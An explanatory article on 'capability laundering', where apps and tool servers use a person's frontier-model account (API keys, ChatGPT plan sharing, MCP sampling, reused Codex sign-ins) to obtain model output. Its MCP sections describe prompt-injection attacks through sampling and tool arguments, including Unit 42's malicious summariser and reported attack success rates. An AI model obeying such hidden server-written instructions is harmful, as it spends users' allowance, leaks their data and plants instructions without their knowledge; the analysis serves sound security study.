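# Capability laundering: when third parties use a person's access to frontier AI models

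## What does it mean for a third party to borrow a user's model access?

Frontier models are the most capable current AI models. The companies that run them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, generally keep the models on their own servers and sell access through accounts. A customer signs up, accepts the company's terms, sends text to the model and gets text back. A website, an add-on for a code editor or an automated agent can also write a request, send it through the customer's account and collect the answer. This is a case of delegated access, in which one party acts with authority that another has granted, and much of it is permitted and useful.

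Capability laundering is borrowing of this kind that gives a third party model output the provider would have refused or limited if the third party had asked directly. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. It compares the practice to money laundering, although a money launderer hides where funds came from, and here the user's access hides who receives the output.

Researchers have named some forms of borrowed access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies "freeloading", in which software turns the free allowance of a chat site or app into an independent programming interface, against the service's conditions. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.) *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses "shadow APIs" for third-party services that offer indirect access to proprietary models, including in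 regions that the official provider blocks. Neither term covers every form. For instance, the freeloading study leaves out access that rests solely on paid subscriptions, but a borrower can use a paid plan just as well as a free one.

### The path of one request

Borrowing model access involves four parties. The provider runs the model and sets the terms for its use. The account holder is the person or organisation whose account authorises and pays for a request. The host is the application the account holder runs to connect to the model, such as a chat client or code editor. The borrower is the third party that writes the request or receives the answer through the account holder's access.

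For example, a user might connect a travel tool to a chat client. The tool's maker wants a model to sort forty museums for a rainy weekend but has no account with any provider, so the tool sends its prompt through the user's client.

| Step | Who wrote the text | Credential attached | Who pays | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool sends a prompt to the chat client | Borrower | None from the provider | Nobody yet | Host, and the account holder if the host displays it |
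| The client forwards the prompt, and the provider checks the account and runs the model | Borrower, perhaps with additions by the host | The account holder's | Account holder | Provider |
| The answer returns to the client | Model | The account holder's connection | No further charge | Host, and the account holder if the host displays it |
| The client passes the answer to the tool | Model | None from the provider | No further charge | Borrower |

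The client forwards the borrower's prompt with the account holder's credential. According to Hou and colleagues, the provider's service then typically validates the credential, identifies the account behind it, checks that account's permissions and usage limits, passes the request to the model and records the usage against the account. None of these steps depends on who wrote the prompt. The final hand-over, from client to tool, happens outside the provider's systems.

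Some arrangements have fewer than four separate parties. For example, a website that holds the user's credential itself is both host and borrower. The account holder may see all of the exchange or none of it, depending on what the host displays.

### Credentials, plans and checks

An API key is a secret string that a program attaches to each request it sends to a provider's programming interface (API). The key authorises the request and determines which account is billed. People who use a chat site sign in instead of handling a key. The service then opens a session and gives their browser or app a cookie or token to send with every later prompt.

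Keys and sessions have always been poorly suited to third parties, because a user who wants an outside app to do something has to give it a secret that grants far more access than the app needs. Web services had this problem with passwords long before AI. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists what goes wrong when a user gives a password to another company's app. The app has to store the password, and it gets overly broad access with no time limit. The user cannot cut off one app without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

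OAuth, which Hardt's document defines, replaces the shared password with a token. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to print her photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service asks for permission, she signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token with a particular scope and lifetime. The printing service uses the token to fetch the photos without receiving her password. In model access, the user takes the woman's place, the outside app takes the printing service's, and the provider both issues and accepts the token. But while the photos are hers to share, a model subscription is a permission that the provider grants on conditions, and those conditions determine whether the user may pass it on, regardless of what the token technically allows.

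A subscription is a regular payment that buys a certain amount of use. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that from December 2026, the Plus, Pro and Business plans measure use of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in tokens. These are the units of information that a model processes and generates, not OAuth tokens. More advanced models and harder tasks generally use up the allowance faster. A subscriber who reaches the limit can wait for it to reset, move to a bigger plan or buy credits. A cap on how much one account may use in a given period is called a rate limit, and providers set rate limits for free accounts too.

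Usage policies and terms of service govern who may use the model, for what purposes and through which channels. OpenAI limits each account to the person who created it and tells anyone else to sign up separately. It explains that a shared login can expose personal data and payment details, and that policy violations are more likely when several people use one account. For its Pro plan, OpenAI prohibits sharing credentials, reselling access and automatically extracting data.

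Enforcing rules about who may use a model requires a way to identify users. Governments require banks to verify customers' identities through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are meant to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes similar vetting for people who seek access to models with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic already asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID in a few situations, such as when a user tries to use certain capabilities, and may also ask for a live selfie, according to its page *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, collects the documents. This check identifies the account holder but cannot establish who writes later prompts sent through the account.

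### Who pays for the recipe site

Suppose a recipe site offers to summarise each long page as a list of steps, and it takes part in subscription sharing, OpenAI's arrangement by which a user lets a partner app draw on the usage included in a ChatGPT plan. A visitor signs in with a ChatGPT account, which, according to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, gives the site only a name, an email address and any profile picture. The site must ask separately to use the visitor's plan, and the visitor can refuse, or agree and cap the amount. Sharing is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. When the visitor presses "summarise", the site writes the prompt, the usage counts against the visitor's plan, and the visitor reads the result.

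The site does this to save money. OpenAI's published rates for its Word, Excel and PowerPoint add-ins give an idea of the scale. Summarizing a 2,000-token page in 200 tokens would use 0.016 credits on the cheapest model listed, GPT-5.6 Luna, and 0.75 credits on the most expensive, GPT-6 Astra. Either amount is trivial for one visitor, but a million summaries would use 16,000 credits on Luna and 750,000 on Astra. If the site paid for them itself, its bill would rise with its audience, whether or not that audience brought in any revenue.

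Users also complain that they pay twice. The credits that extend a ChatGPT plan are not API credits, so a subscriber who pastes an API key into an outside app starts a second bill. A subscriber who uses an app with its own AI charge also pays again for much the same thing. *Login With Chatgpt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, requested a way to use a Plus plan's limits in other companies' apps instead of the developer's API. Another post, *Feature Request*, proposed in more detail that the user approve a token for one app, with a list of allowed models, a monthly spending cap, an expiry date and a button to revoke it. The developer would then no longer carry the full cost of running the model. One example in the post is a video game that is allowed to spend $3 a month on dialogue.

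Software makers have built tools that use a person's existing model access. In May 2026 the code editor Zed (2026) announced that users could run OpenAI's models in its agent through "the subscription you already have". Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)* describes a similar sign-in for its own agent, with usage billed to the user's plan and no API key needed. The early version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, had a feature called sampling that let a tool request answers from the user's model. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) describes this as working with "no server API keys necessary". Model Context Protocol's *Client concepts* lists the feature as deprecated since the protocol version of July 28, 2026.

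Providers stand to gain too. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Growing Ecosystem Play*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting ChatGPT to be "people's personal AI subscription", and a subscription that works in many apps is harder to give up. But a flat fee makes sense only if subscribers use roughly as much as the provider expected. Puter's *OpenAI OAuth* points out that a plan priced for chat can end up being used for automated workloads. Puter has an interest in saying this, because it sells a rival arrangement in which users pay for an app's model calls from a Puter balance, but the point seems right.

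### The same traffic from a firm the provider refuses

Some firms cannot get an account of their own. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars entities from its services, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions Anthropic does not support, such as China. Anthropic argued that governments could compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that the firms would use its models to advance their own by distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. It wrote that companies from these regions had continued to gain access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

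In a different, hypothetical route, the firm runs a free writing tool that visitors connect to their own model accounts. When a visitor asks for help with a letter, the tool provides it. The tool also uses the same connection to send prompts that the firm has chosen for its own purposes, and the firm keeps the answers. Each visitor unknowingly pays for a small part of this use.

The writing tool and the recipe site look very similar to the provider. In both cases, a real customer, who may have shown a passport, has approved a connection. The credential is valid and the account is within its limits. The prompts are for summaries and rewritten paragraphs, like millions of others. Checking each account separately would reveal nothing wrong with either.

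The resemblance is not complete. When a user goes through *Sign in with ChatGPT*, OpenAI may record an identifier for the outside application, the permissions it requested and the user's decision, so the two sites would at least appear as different applications. That record is useful, but it does not show who owns the company behind the app or where the answers go afterwards. A pasted API key shows even less, because it identifies only the account or project that issued it. Behaviour over time might expose the firm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* borrows warning signs from banking, such as usage above the expected volume, abrupt changes in an account's activity and changes in its ownership. However, each of these signs concerns a single account, and a firm with thousands of visitors does not need to use any one visitor's account heavily.

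Employers that deploy AI agents have a related difficulty tracing an agent's actions to a person. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025), the security executive Jason Keirstead considers a company whose 100,000 employees all use AI that connects to other systems through MCP, and concludes that "your identity traceability is now a total disaster". A model provider has even less information, because the party it wants to identify may have no relationship with it.

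### Would the provider have said no?

A single request can look the same whether or not it involves capability laundering, so the definition depends on who is borrowing the access. Borrowing counts as laundering if the provider would have refused or limited the borrower had the borrower asked directly and given its true identity and purpose. The provider's published rules on regions, ages, uses and quantities are often enough to determine this.

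The recipe site's borrowing is not laundering, because OpenAI would presumably have sold it the same summaries through the API, and charging for access is different from refusing it. The writing tool's borrowing is laundering at any provider with a rule like Anthropic's. How much a third party obtains can matter as well as who it is. If the recipe site began storing summaries in its own database, and gathered more through its visitors than the provider would have allowed on the site's own account, it would be getting around a limit, and the borrowing would become laundering even though each summary was harmless.

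Borrowing can be permitted delegation, a breach of terms or theft, depending on who agreed to it. In permitted delegation, both the account holder and the provider have agreed. In a breach of terms, the account holder has agreed but the provider's rules forbid it. In theft, neither has agreed. Laundering can occur in all three cases.

Capability laundering is least likely under permitted delegation, particularly where the provider chooses the apps. OpenAI launched *Sign in with ChatGPT* with a limited set of partners, and choosing partners lets a provider decide in advance which third parties to accept. That decision can go out of date. A partner might come under new owners whom the provider would refuse, or might pass answers on to somebody else, while its users continue to see the same consent screen.

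Breaches of terms are common, and many do not involve laundering. Hou and colleagues examined 62 services whose terms they could obtain and found that 48 restricted account sharing and 50 restricted redistribution, either outright or conditionally. Someone who lends a ChatGPT password to a flatmate breaks OpenAI's rule, but OpenAI advises the flatmate to open an account, so the flatmate gains nothing that OpenAI would have withheld. Lending becomes capability laundering when the provider would have kept the borrower out. Anthropic lists use by under-18s and accounts created from unsupported locations among its grounds for a ban, so a fifteen-year-old using a parent's Claude account receives output that Anthropic would have refused. This counts as capability laundering because the definition is wide enough to include cases where no one is harmed and the borrower intends no harm.

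When someone steals access, for example through a stolen session, the test separates two motives that look identical in the victim's usage log. A thief who could have bought an account is only avoiding a bill, and the account holder or the provider bears the loss. A thief whom the provider would have turned away also gets access they could not have bought.

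## How does a tool server get answers from the user's model under the Model Context Protocol?

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, the travel tool that needed forty museums sorted is called a server, meaning a program that offers tools or data to a host. In ordinary use, a user types a question, the model picks a tool from those the connected servers offer, the host calls the tool, and the server returns a result. The server needs no model because it only looks something up or carries out an action.

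Sampling reverses this, because the server sends the prompt and receives the model's answer. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, illustrates the appeal with a tool that summarises files. Without sampling, the developer has to build a summarising program into the server. Sampling lets the server send the file's text to the user's model and pass on the summary, so the developer doesn't have to supply or pay for a model.

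### The request, field by field

A sampling request is a short structured message. The example below follows the format of the July 2026 specification, with wording written for the museum tool. Notes appear after the double slashes.

```
{
  "method": "sampling/createMessage",
  "params": {
    "messages": [{
      "role": "user",                        // same label as the user's own words
      "content": {
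        "type": "text",
        "text": "Sort these 40 museums for a rainy weekend: ..."  // server's text
      }
    }],
    "systemPrompt": "You are a travel editor.",   // host may change or ignore
    "modelPreferences": {
      "hints": [{ "name": "claude" }],            // a suggestion only
      "costPriority": 0.8,
      "intelligencePriority": 0.5
    },
    "maxTokens": 600                              // required; host must respect it
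  }
}
```

The server supplies the entire prompt in the `messages` field. The prompt can be a single question, or it can include images, audio or several earlier messages. MCP has only two roles, "user" and "assistant", so the server's prompt has the same label as something the account holder typed.

The server can use the `systemPrompt` field to propose a standing instruction about how the model should behave, but the host may rewrite it or leave it out without telling the server.

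The server does not know which models the user can reach, so it sends its preferences and the host chooses the model. The server can send hints, which are fragments of model names in order of preference, and weights between 0 and 1 for low cost, speed and intelligence. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a host that has no access to Claude and runs a request for Claude Sonnet on Gemini 1.5 Pro instead. A borrower who wants one particular model may therefore not get it, but the answer includes the name of the model that produced it.

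The `maxTokens` field limits the length of each answer, and it is the only setting that the host must respect. The specification recommends, but does not require, that hosts limit the rate of a server's requests.

After settling these details, the host sends the prompt to the provider with the account holder's credential. The server gets back the model's text, its name and usually the reason it stopped, such as reaching the token limit. The request has no field that identifies the company behind the server, and the specification has no step in which the host tells the provider that a server wrote the prompt.

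### What the user gets to review

Since its first version, the Model Context Protocol's sampling specification has recommended "a human in the loop with the ability to deny sampling requests". Hosts should let users read and edit each prompt before it goes to the model, and read each answer before it goes to the server. In technical standards, MUST marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The token limit is a MUST but human review is only a SHOULD, so a host that forwards every prompt without telling the user ignores the recommendation but still complies with the protocol.

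Hosts give users different kinds of control over sampling. When Microsoft's code editor VS Code added the feature, Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025) told users in *The Complete MCP Experience* that servers could now "use your existing model subscription", and showed a menu for choosing which models each server may use. *Copilot CLI Weekly* described a March 2026 prerelease of GitHub's command-line assistant in which the user approves each request separately.

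In VS Code, the subscription is typically to GitHub Copilot, which offers models from several companies. The company that trained the model then deals with GitHub and may have no account for the user, let alone the server.

Even careful review mainly protects the user's data and allowance, and does little to enforce the provider's rules about who may use the model. The user can check that a prompt about museums is really about museums, but cannot see where the answer goes once the server has it. The user also has little reason to wonder whether the tool's owner is a company the provider would turn away.

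### Tool use inside sampling

At first, each sampling request produced one answer. The November 2025 specification expanded sampling, following *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025), a proposal meant to let servers "run their own agentic loops using the client's tokens". In an agentic loop, a model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again.

The specification's example is a question about the weather in Paris and London. The server sends the question along with the definition of a weather tool. The model replies with two requests to use the tool, one for each city. The server runs both lookups and sends a second sampling request containing the conversation so far and the two results. The model then writes a comparison. The server can repeat the cycle any number of times, although the specification recommends that both sides set a limit.

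This made sampling much more useful to a borrower. A server could now run a whole agent on the user's account and choose that agent's tools, including tools it had not registered with the host.

It also made review more tedious. In the specification's diagram, the user approves four things to get one answer about the weather: the first prompt, the model's tool calls, the follow-up prompt and the final text. Each further round of tool use would add two more. A user who faces a long series of requests will probably start approving them without reading them.

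### Unit 42's malicious summariser

Unit 42 built a malicious server to find out what sampling would allow. The team added a code-summarising tool to a demonstration server that Anthropic publishes to exercise all of MCP's features. The tool worked, but it also added hidden instructions to the prompts it sent through sampling. Unit 42 connected the server to a widely used coding assistant, which it chose not to name. The team assumed that the assistant and the model were working properly and that the user had already installed the server.

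In the first test, the hidden instruction was to write a short story after the summary. The model wrote about 1,000 extra words, which the user paid for. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw an ordinary summary, while the server's log contained the full story.

In the second test, the server got the model to include an instruction in its answer. The answer became part of the conversation, so when the user asked a follow-up question, the assistant replied in pirate speak. A real attacker would presumably choose an instruction with a less noticeable effect.

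The third test made the model call a second tool to write its full response to a file on the user's computer. The response mentioned the file, but in the middle of the summary, where a user could easily miss it.

The first test is the most relevant to capability laundering, because the server used someone else's account to get text for itself. Neither the user nor the provider had agreed to the story, so this was theft, though a very small one. It would have been laundering if the server's owner had been someone the provider refuses to serve. The other two tests show harm to the user, and an attacker could want those results without caring about the model's output.

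These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. Unit 42 tested one assistant and reported no success rates. It also acknowledged that the first attack stayed hidden because that assistant condenses tool output. Another host might display the story in full, and the user would notice at once.

### Did the three unmarked hosts have sampling?

A host could make such attacks easier to spot by showing which prompts come from servers. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found no such marking in Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 or Continue 0.9. They partly blame the specification, which lets servers use the "user" role without requiring hosts to display those messages differently from the user's own, and they propose tagging every sampling request with its origin.

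A simpler explanation for the missing markings is that these hosts probably did not support sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a list that volunteers maintain, showed no sampling for any of the three in May 2026. Glama's *Example Clients*, an older copy from early January 2026, close to when the paper appeared, also seems to mark the feature as absent in all three. On Cursor's forum, a user asked for sampling in *MCP Sampling Support* because it was "still missing". It seems unlikely that the three hosts offered sampling in the versions that Maloyan and Namiot examined and dropped it later. If they never had it, they had no server-written sampling prompts to mark, and the finding is weak evidence of how hosts that do support sampling present such prompts.

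The paper's attack figures come from a separate experiment, in which Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with five MCP servers and three models, and compared the results with equivalent tools connected without MCP. The attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% of the time with it. Attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time, but this figure has no non-MCP comparison because the ordinary tools had no sampling feature to attack.

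| Model | Sampling attack succeeded | Attacker extracted sensitive data | Effect lasted across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.1% | 61.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 42.1% | 31.7% |

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less vulnerable to the attacks. Maloyan and Namiot recorded the attacks with clients they had modified and do not report running them in Claude Desktop, Cursor or Continue, so the 67.2% does not measure the risk to people who use those products.

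One of the paper's broader criticisms also seems mistaken. The paper warns that a server could declare only access to data and start sampling later, which assumes that servers declare sampling as one of their capabilities. Under the specification, the host declares support for sampling. A server can send a sampling request to a host that has not declared support, but that host would normally have no code for answering it.

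These figures measure how often a server can turn a model against its user, but a borrower who only wants an answer does not need to do that. A plain question works whenever the host forwards it and the model answers.

### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling

The version of July 28, 2026 deprecates sampling, which means the feature still works but developers should not build anything new on it. The change began as SEP-2577, one of the numbered proposals for changing MCP. The core maintainer Kurtis Van Gent filed it on April 15, only weeks after the GitHub prerelease that added sampling, according to *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging* (Dumbris, 2026).

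The proposal's main argument is that sampling requires too much work from developers for too little use. According to Model Context Protocol, a proper implementation needs approval screens, a way to choose models, security measures and, since November 2025, support for tool loops. Few hosts had done all this, even though sampling had been available since 2024. In May 2026, only 17 of the roughly 113 applications on the client list offered sampling, two of them only in part. But VS Code is one of the 17, so many more people may be able to use sampling than the number of applications suggests.

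Security was another reason to deprecate sampling. The proposal also deprecates two other features, and it describes sampling as the most security-sensitive of the three because it exposes users to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and data theft. The proposal does not discuss who pays for the answers or whether a provider would have served the company behind the server, so if deprecation makes laundering harder, that will be a side effect.

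Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the earliest version that could remove sampling as the first one released on or after July 28, 2027, and the maintainers may wait longer. Even after sampling is removed, a host and a server that both support an older version of MCP can keep using it with each other.

### The same request in a new envelope

The July 2026 version also changed how sampling requests travel. Previously, the host and server kept a connection open, and the server used it to send requests of its own. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers had long wanted to get rid of these open connections because they made servers harder to run at scale. Now the host sends every request and the server only replies. This might seem to rule out sampling, but the maintainers provided a replacement called a multi-round-trip request. For the museum tool, it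 works as follows:

1. The host calls the museum tool.
2. The server replies that it needs something before it can finish, and encloses a sampling request in the format shown earlier.
3. The host presents the request for review if it follows the recommendation, and runs the prompt on the user's model.
4. The host calls the museum tool again and attaches the model's answer.
5. The server returns its finished result, or encloses another sampling request.

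If the user refuses at the third step, the host can simply stop, because the server is not waiting for a reply.

Under the new arrangement, a server can request an answer from the user's model only in reply to a call from the host, so a tool that nobody is using cannot start sampling. However, one call can lead to many rounds of requests, and the server can still send the same prompts as before.

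The official advice on what to do instead is inconsistent. Model Context Protocol's changelog for the new version recommends that servers stop sampling and connect directly to providers' programming interfaces, which makes the developer a provider's customer. But Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, which documents the official Python library, warns that the old kind of sampling request fails on new connections and tells developers to enclose the request in a reply instead. The host then handles the request with the same code as before, so the developer continues to use other people's accounts.

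### What changes if servers call providers directly

If the museum tool's maker follows the advice in the changelog and gets its own API key, it becomes the account holder. The provider can then check who the maker is and where it is based, apply a rate limit to its total use, and close its account if it breaks the rules. The maker also has to pay, which it could avoid with sampling. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI software, still documents an add-on that sends a server's model requests through sampling. The documentation lists not needing separate API keys or subscriptions as one of the add-on's advantages.

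Direct access solves the identification problem for makers like this one, but they were not laundering anything, since the provider would have sold them the answers anyway. A company that Anthropic refuses to serve cannot get a key, so it cannot follow the advice. Its best option is to keep sampling for as long as popular hosts allow it.

The effect on laundering therefore depends more on the hosts than on the servers. If VS Code and the other hosts remove sampling, no server can use this route. In late October 2026, modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients* compared the documentation of five hosts. VS Code still advertised sampling, and was the only one of the five that did. The comparison also tested Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which did not declare support for sampling when it connected to a server.

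The advice to call providers directly also doesn't specify whose API key the server should use. A server that asks each user to paste in a key also calls the provider directly, but its requests still go through the user's account. This could be worse for the user than sampling, because the server would hold the key and no host could show the user the prompts for approval.

### Answers that arrive as tool arguments

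A server can also obtain text from the user's model without any sampling feature. For each tool it offers, a server publishes a name, a description and a list of arguments, which are the information the tool needs. The model reads these and fills in the arguments when it calls the tool. Many arguments are short, such as a city or a date, but some can be long. When a programmer asks an assistant to report a bug, the model may write several hundred words in the "description" argument of a bug-tracking tool, and the host sends them to the server.

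Tools are supposed to work this way, and it is normally permitted delegation. But the museum tool could use it in place of sampling. If one of the tool's arguments were a ranked list of museums with reasons, the model would have to do the sorting before calling the tool. The server would then receive the finished list even if sampling were removed from MCP.

MCP's own documents describe related uses of arguments. Chafik notes that developers who want a model's answer in a fixed format commonly give the model a single tool and require it to use that tool, so that the answer arrives as arguments. For servers that need to keep information between calls, the July 2026 release post recommends issuing an identifier and having the model pass it back as an argument. In Unit 42's third test, the model passed its complete response as an argument to a file-writing tool that the malicious server had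 supplied.

This method gives the borrower less control than sampling does. The server cannot suggest a model, set a system prompt or impose a token limit. It has to wait for a conversation in which the model has reason to call the tool. The host may also show the arguments to the user before sending them, and the user might notice a long essay in a museum search.

Tools are far more widely available than sampling. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *MCPXKIT* that every MCP client supports tools. They also found that AI agents rely heavily on tools' descriptions and often treat them as the user's instructions, which suggests that a model will usually supply whatever an argument's description calls for. Their experiments concerned attacks on users, such as deleting files and stealing keys, so their results don't show how much useful text a server could collect through arguments.

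This is laundering only if the provider would have refused to serve the company behind the server. A single bug report written by Claude is worth very little to a company that Anthropic excludes, but a popular tool might collect millions, which the company could use for distillation.

The provider has somewhat more information than it does with sampling. The tool's name, description and arguments all pass through the model, so the provider can see that a tool is involved and what text the model wrote for it. When the provider also makes the host, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it can find out which server the user connected, but it would still have to work out who owns that server.

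## How else can an app run on its user's model account?

An app can also use its user's model account without MCP. At least six designs allow this, and the developer doesn't pay for the model in any of them. They differ in who holds the credential, who writes the prompts, what the provider can see, what limits apply to the app and how the user can cut it off. These differences determine how much a dishonest app could take and whether anyone is likely to notice.

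### Pasting an API key into the app

In the simplest design, the user creates an API key on the provider's website and pastes it into the app's settings. Developers call this "bring your own key". Zed offers it alongside ChatGPT sign-in, for people and companies that prefer to pay by usage.

The app writes the prompts and attaches the key to them. A desktop app can keep the key on the user's computer, but a website often stores it on its own servers, where the site's maker can use it even when the user is away. Anyone who has the key can normally use it, so a thief who copies it from the site can spend as freely as the user.

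The provider can see which account or project a key belongs to and which network address each request comes from, but not necessarily the name of the app. If the recipe site sends all its requests from its own servers, requests using the keys of thousands of unrelated customers will come from the same few addresses. The provider could probably detect this pattern if it looked for it.

Limits on speed and spending generally apply to a whole account or project. A user who pastes one key into five apps can't set a limit for the recipe site alone, and deleting the key cuts off all five. This is close to the password problem Hardt described, although a user can avoid some of it by creating a separate key for each app. Deleting a key has the advantage of working at the provider's end, so any copies the app has kept or shared stop working too.

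An API key also gives the app more options than a subscription does. Docker, whose agent accepts both, notes that a key gives access to OpenAI's full catalogue of API models and control over settings such as temperature, which affects how varied the answers are. The drawback is that a ChatGPT subscriber pays twice. In late October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced promotional API credits for eligible Pro and Business customers, which could cover part of the second bill.

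### Subscription sharing, step by step

OpenAI introduced subscription sharing on September 29, 2026, at DevDay, its developer conference. According to Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026), the database service Supabase had already added the sign-in button as a beta feature in late July, and OpenAI named Supabase as one of six launch partners on August 2. At that point the button only replaced a password. A developer who used it to open the Supabase dashboard was not paying for any of Supabase's model use.

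OpenAI has kept identity and payment apart since then. If the recipe site is a partner, a visitor goes through these steps:

1. The visitor selects "Sign in with ChatGPT" or "Continue with ChatGPT" on the site.
2. OpenAI shows the visitor which identity details the site will receive. If the visitor continues, the site creates an account or links an existing one.
3. The site asks separately for permission to use the visitor's ChatGPT plan. The visitor can refuse and still stay signed in.
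4. A visitor who agrees can set a limit for this one site. Letting the site spend purchased credits as well requires another opt-in.
5. The site writes a prompt and sends it to the model, and the usage counts toward the visitor's existing allowance.
6. The site displays the summary. It may still charge the visitor for its own service.

Permission to use the plan does not give the site access to the visitor's ChatGPT conversations or memory. An app has to ask separately for other data. OpenAI gives the example of HubSpot, which makes marketing software and can request access to a customer's ChatGPT advertising account. A person could therefore let HubSpot manage their advertisements, charge its model use to their plan, or do both.

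Public descriptions differ on how widely sharing is available. The September release notes describe it as a limited preview for eligible Plus and Pro subscribers, while OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* also lists it as a benefit of the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI may have extended the preview after launch. Reports of the number of partners vary more. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, put it at about 15, but other launch coverage reported more than 60 partner products. Some partners may have several products, though they would have to average about four or more each to account for the whole difference.

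### What a partner app can use up

A partner app's usage comes out of the same allowance as the subscriber's own. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reported that from December one allowance would cover Codex, Work (ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks) and all chat except Instant, the quick-reply mode. A subscriber who gives the recipe site a generous limit could run short while writing code. OpenAI had not said how large the new allowance would be, which makes it hard to choose a sensible limit for an app.

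A subscriber can turn on automatic reload, which buys more credits whenever the balance falls below a chosen minimum. If that subscriber also lets the recipe site spend credits, the site's prompts could presumably trigger purchases, up to any monthly maximum the subscriber has set. OpenAI warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" does not add an approval step in Work or Codex, so subscribers can't rely on it to restrain a partner app.

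OpenAI forbids users to transfer, resell or give away credits, but a subscriber can let the recipe site run ten credits' worth of prompts. For an app that only needs answers, this is almost as useful as receiving the credits, though OpenAI stays involved and can stop the arrangement. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, approving a tool does not lift the ban on sharing credentials or reselling access.

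### What the documentation leaves open

OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, lists one called "Using your ChatGPT plan in other apps and sites". OpenAI's pages on signing in, Plus and credits refer readers elsewhere for eligibility and usage controls. None of the three covers how to withdraw an approval or what happens when a task reaches an app's limit before finishing.

They also don't explain what OpenAI records when a partner sends a prompt. The page on signing in covers only what OpenAI collects when a user signs in or grants permission. But OpenAI could not enforce the per-app limit on the recipe site without tracking that site's usage, so it very likely knows which app is behind each request, which is more than it learns from a pasted key.

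The page on signing in gives developers less information, offering only a form to register their interest in becoming partners. OpenAI does not say there what it checks before accepting a partner, whether it looks into who owns the company, or whether a partner may store the answers and use them for something else. These questions matter most for capability laundering because a partner's users have no practical way to investigate them.

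### Apps that reuse Codex's sign-in

Some apps use ChatGPT plans through a route that predates the partner programme. Codex lets users sign in with a ChatGPT account instead of an API key, and every ChatGPT plan includes some Codex usage, according to OpenAI. Other developers have built the same sign-in into their own apps, which then send prompts to the service that normally handles Codex requests.

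Grida's *ChatGPT Subscription Native Provider Specification* describes how a design app runs on its user's ChatGPT subscription. The app opens OpenAI's sign-in page in the user's browser. The user signs in and chooses an account or workspace, and the browser returns a temporary code to the app. The app exchanges the code for an access token, which authorises requests, and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

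The app keeps these tokens on the user's computer. Docker stores them in a file that only the computer's owner can read and renews the access token automatically, so the user may not see the sign-in page again for a long time. LiteLLM, a software library that lets programs call many models in the same way, handles sign-in by showing the user a web address and a code to enter there. The user first has to allow this kind of sign-in in ChatGPT's security settings. In a business workspace, an administrator has to allow it.

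The app writes the prompts, as it would with a pasted key. Grida's specification says that ChatGPT supplies "model capacity only", while Grida's software controls the prompts, tools and session record. The prompts don't have to be about programming. One of Docker's examples asks the model to describe the shapes and colours in a picture.

#### Whose name is on the request

With OAuth, an app gives the sign-in server an identifier that shows which app is requesting access. Codex's identifier is public, and Grida uses it by default. Docker does too, according to pkg.go.dev's *chatgpt* (2026), part of Docker's code documentation. When a user signs in through Grida or Docker, the server therefore receives Codex's identifier.

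OpenAI may be able to recognise these apps in other ways, such as by the standing instructions they send. The identifier should be the simplest way to tell apps apart, but it does not distinguish Grida from Docker, or either of them from a malicious app. OpenAI therefore learns less about the app from this design than from subscription sharing, even though the user sees a genuine OpenAI sign-in page in both cases.

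Grida warns in its specification that using the public identifier is no evidence of OpenAI's approval, and it requires the feature to stay labelled as experimental until Grida has settled the legal and support questions with OpenAI. Zed, by contrast, announced its ChatGPT sign-in as work done with OpenAI and thanked the company for supporting outside tools. A working sign-in doesn't show that OpenAI's terms cover a particular app, and a user can't find out by looking at the sign-in page.

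Zed and Grida also let users run Codex itself inside their software through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard for connecting editors to agents. Codex then holds the sign-in, assembles the prompts and manages its own tools, while the app passes on the user's requests and displays the results. This would give a borrower less control over the prompts, because OpenAI's program sits between the app and the model.

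#### Limits and signing out

An app that reuses the sign-in draws on the user's plan allowance. Roomote, an agent service, shows its users how much they have left in the current five-hour and weekly periods, but it warns that the unofficial OpenAI source for these figures may disappear. Neither Docker's nor Grida's documentation describes a separate limit for the app. If one app uses up the allowance, the user also has to wait to continue their own work in Codex.

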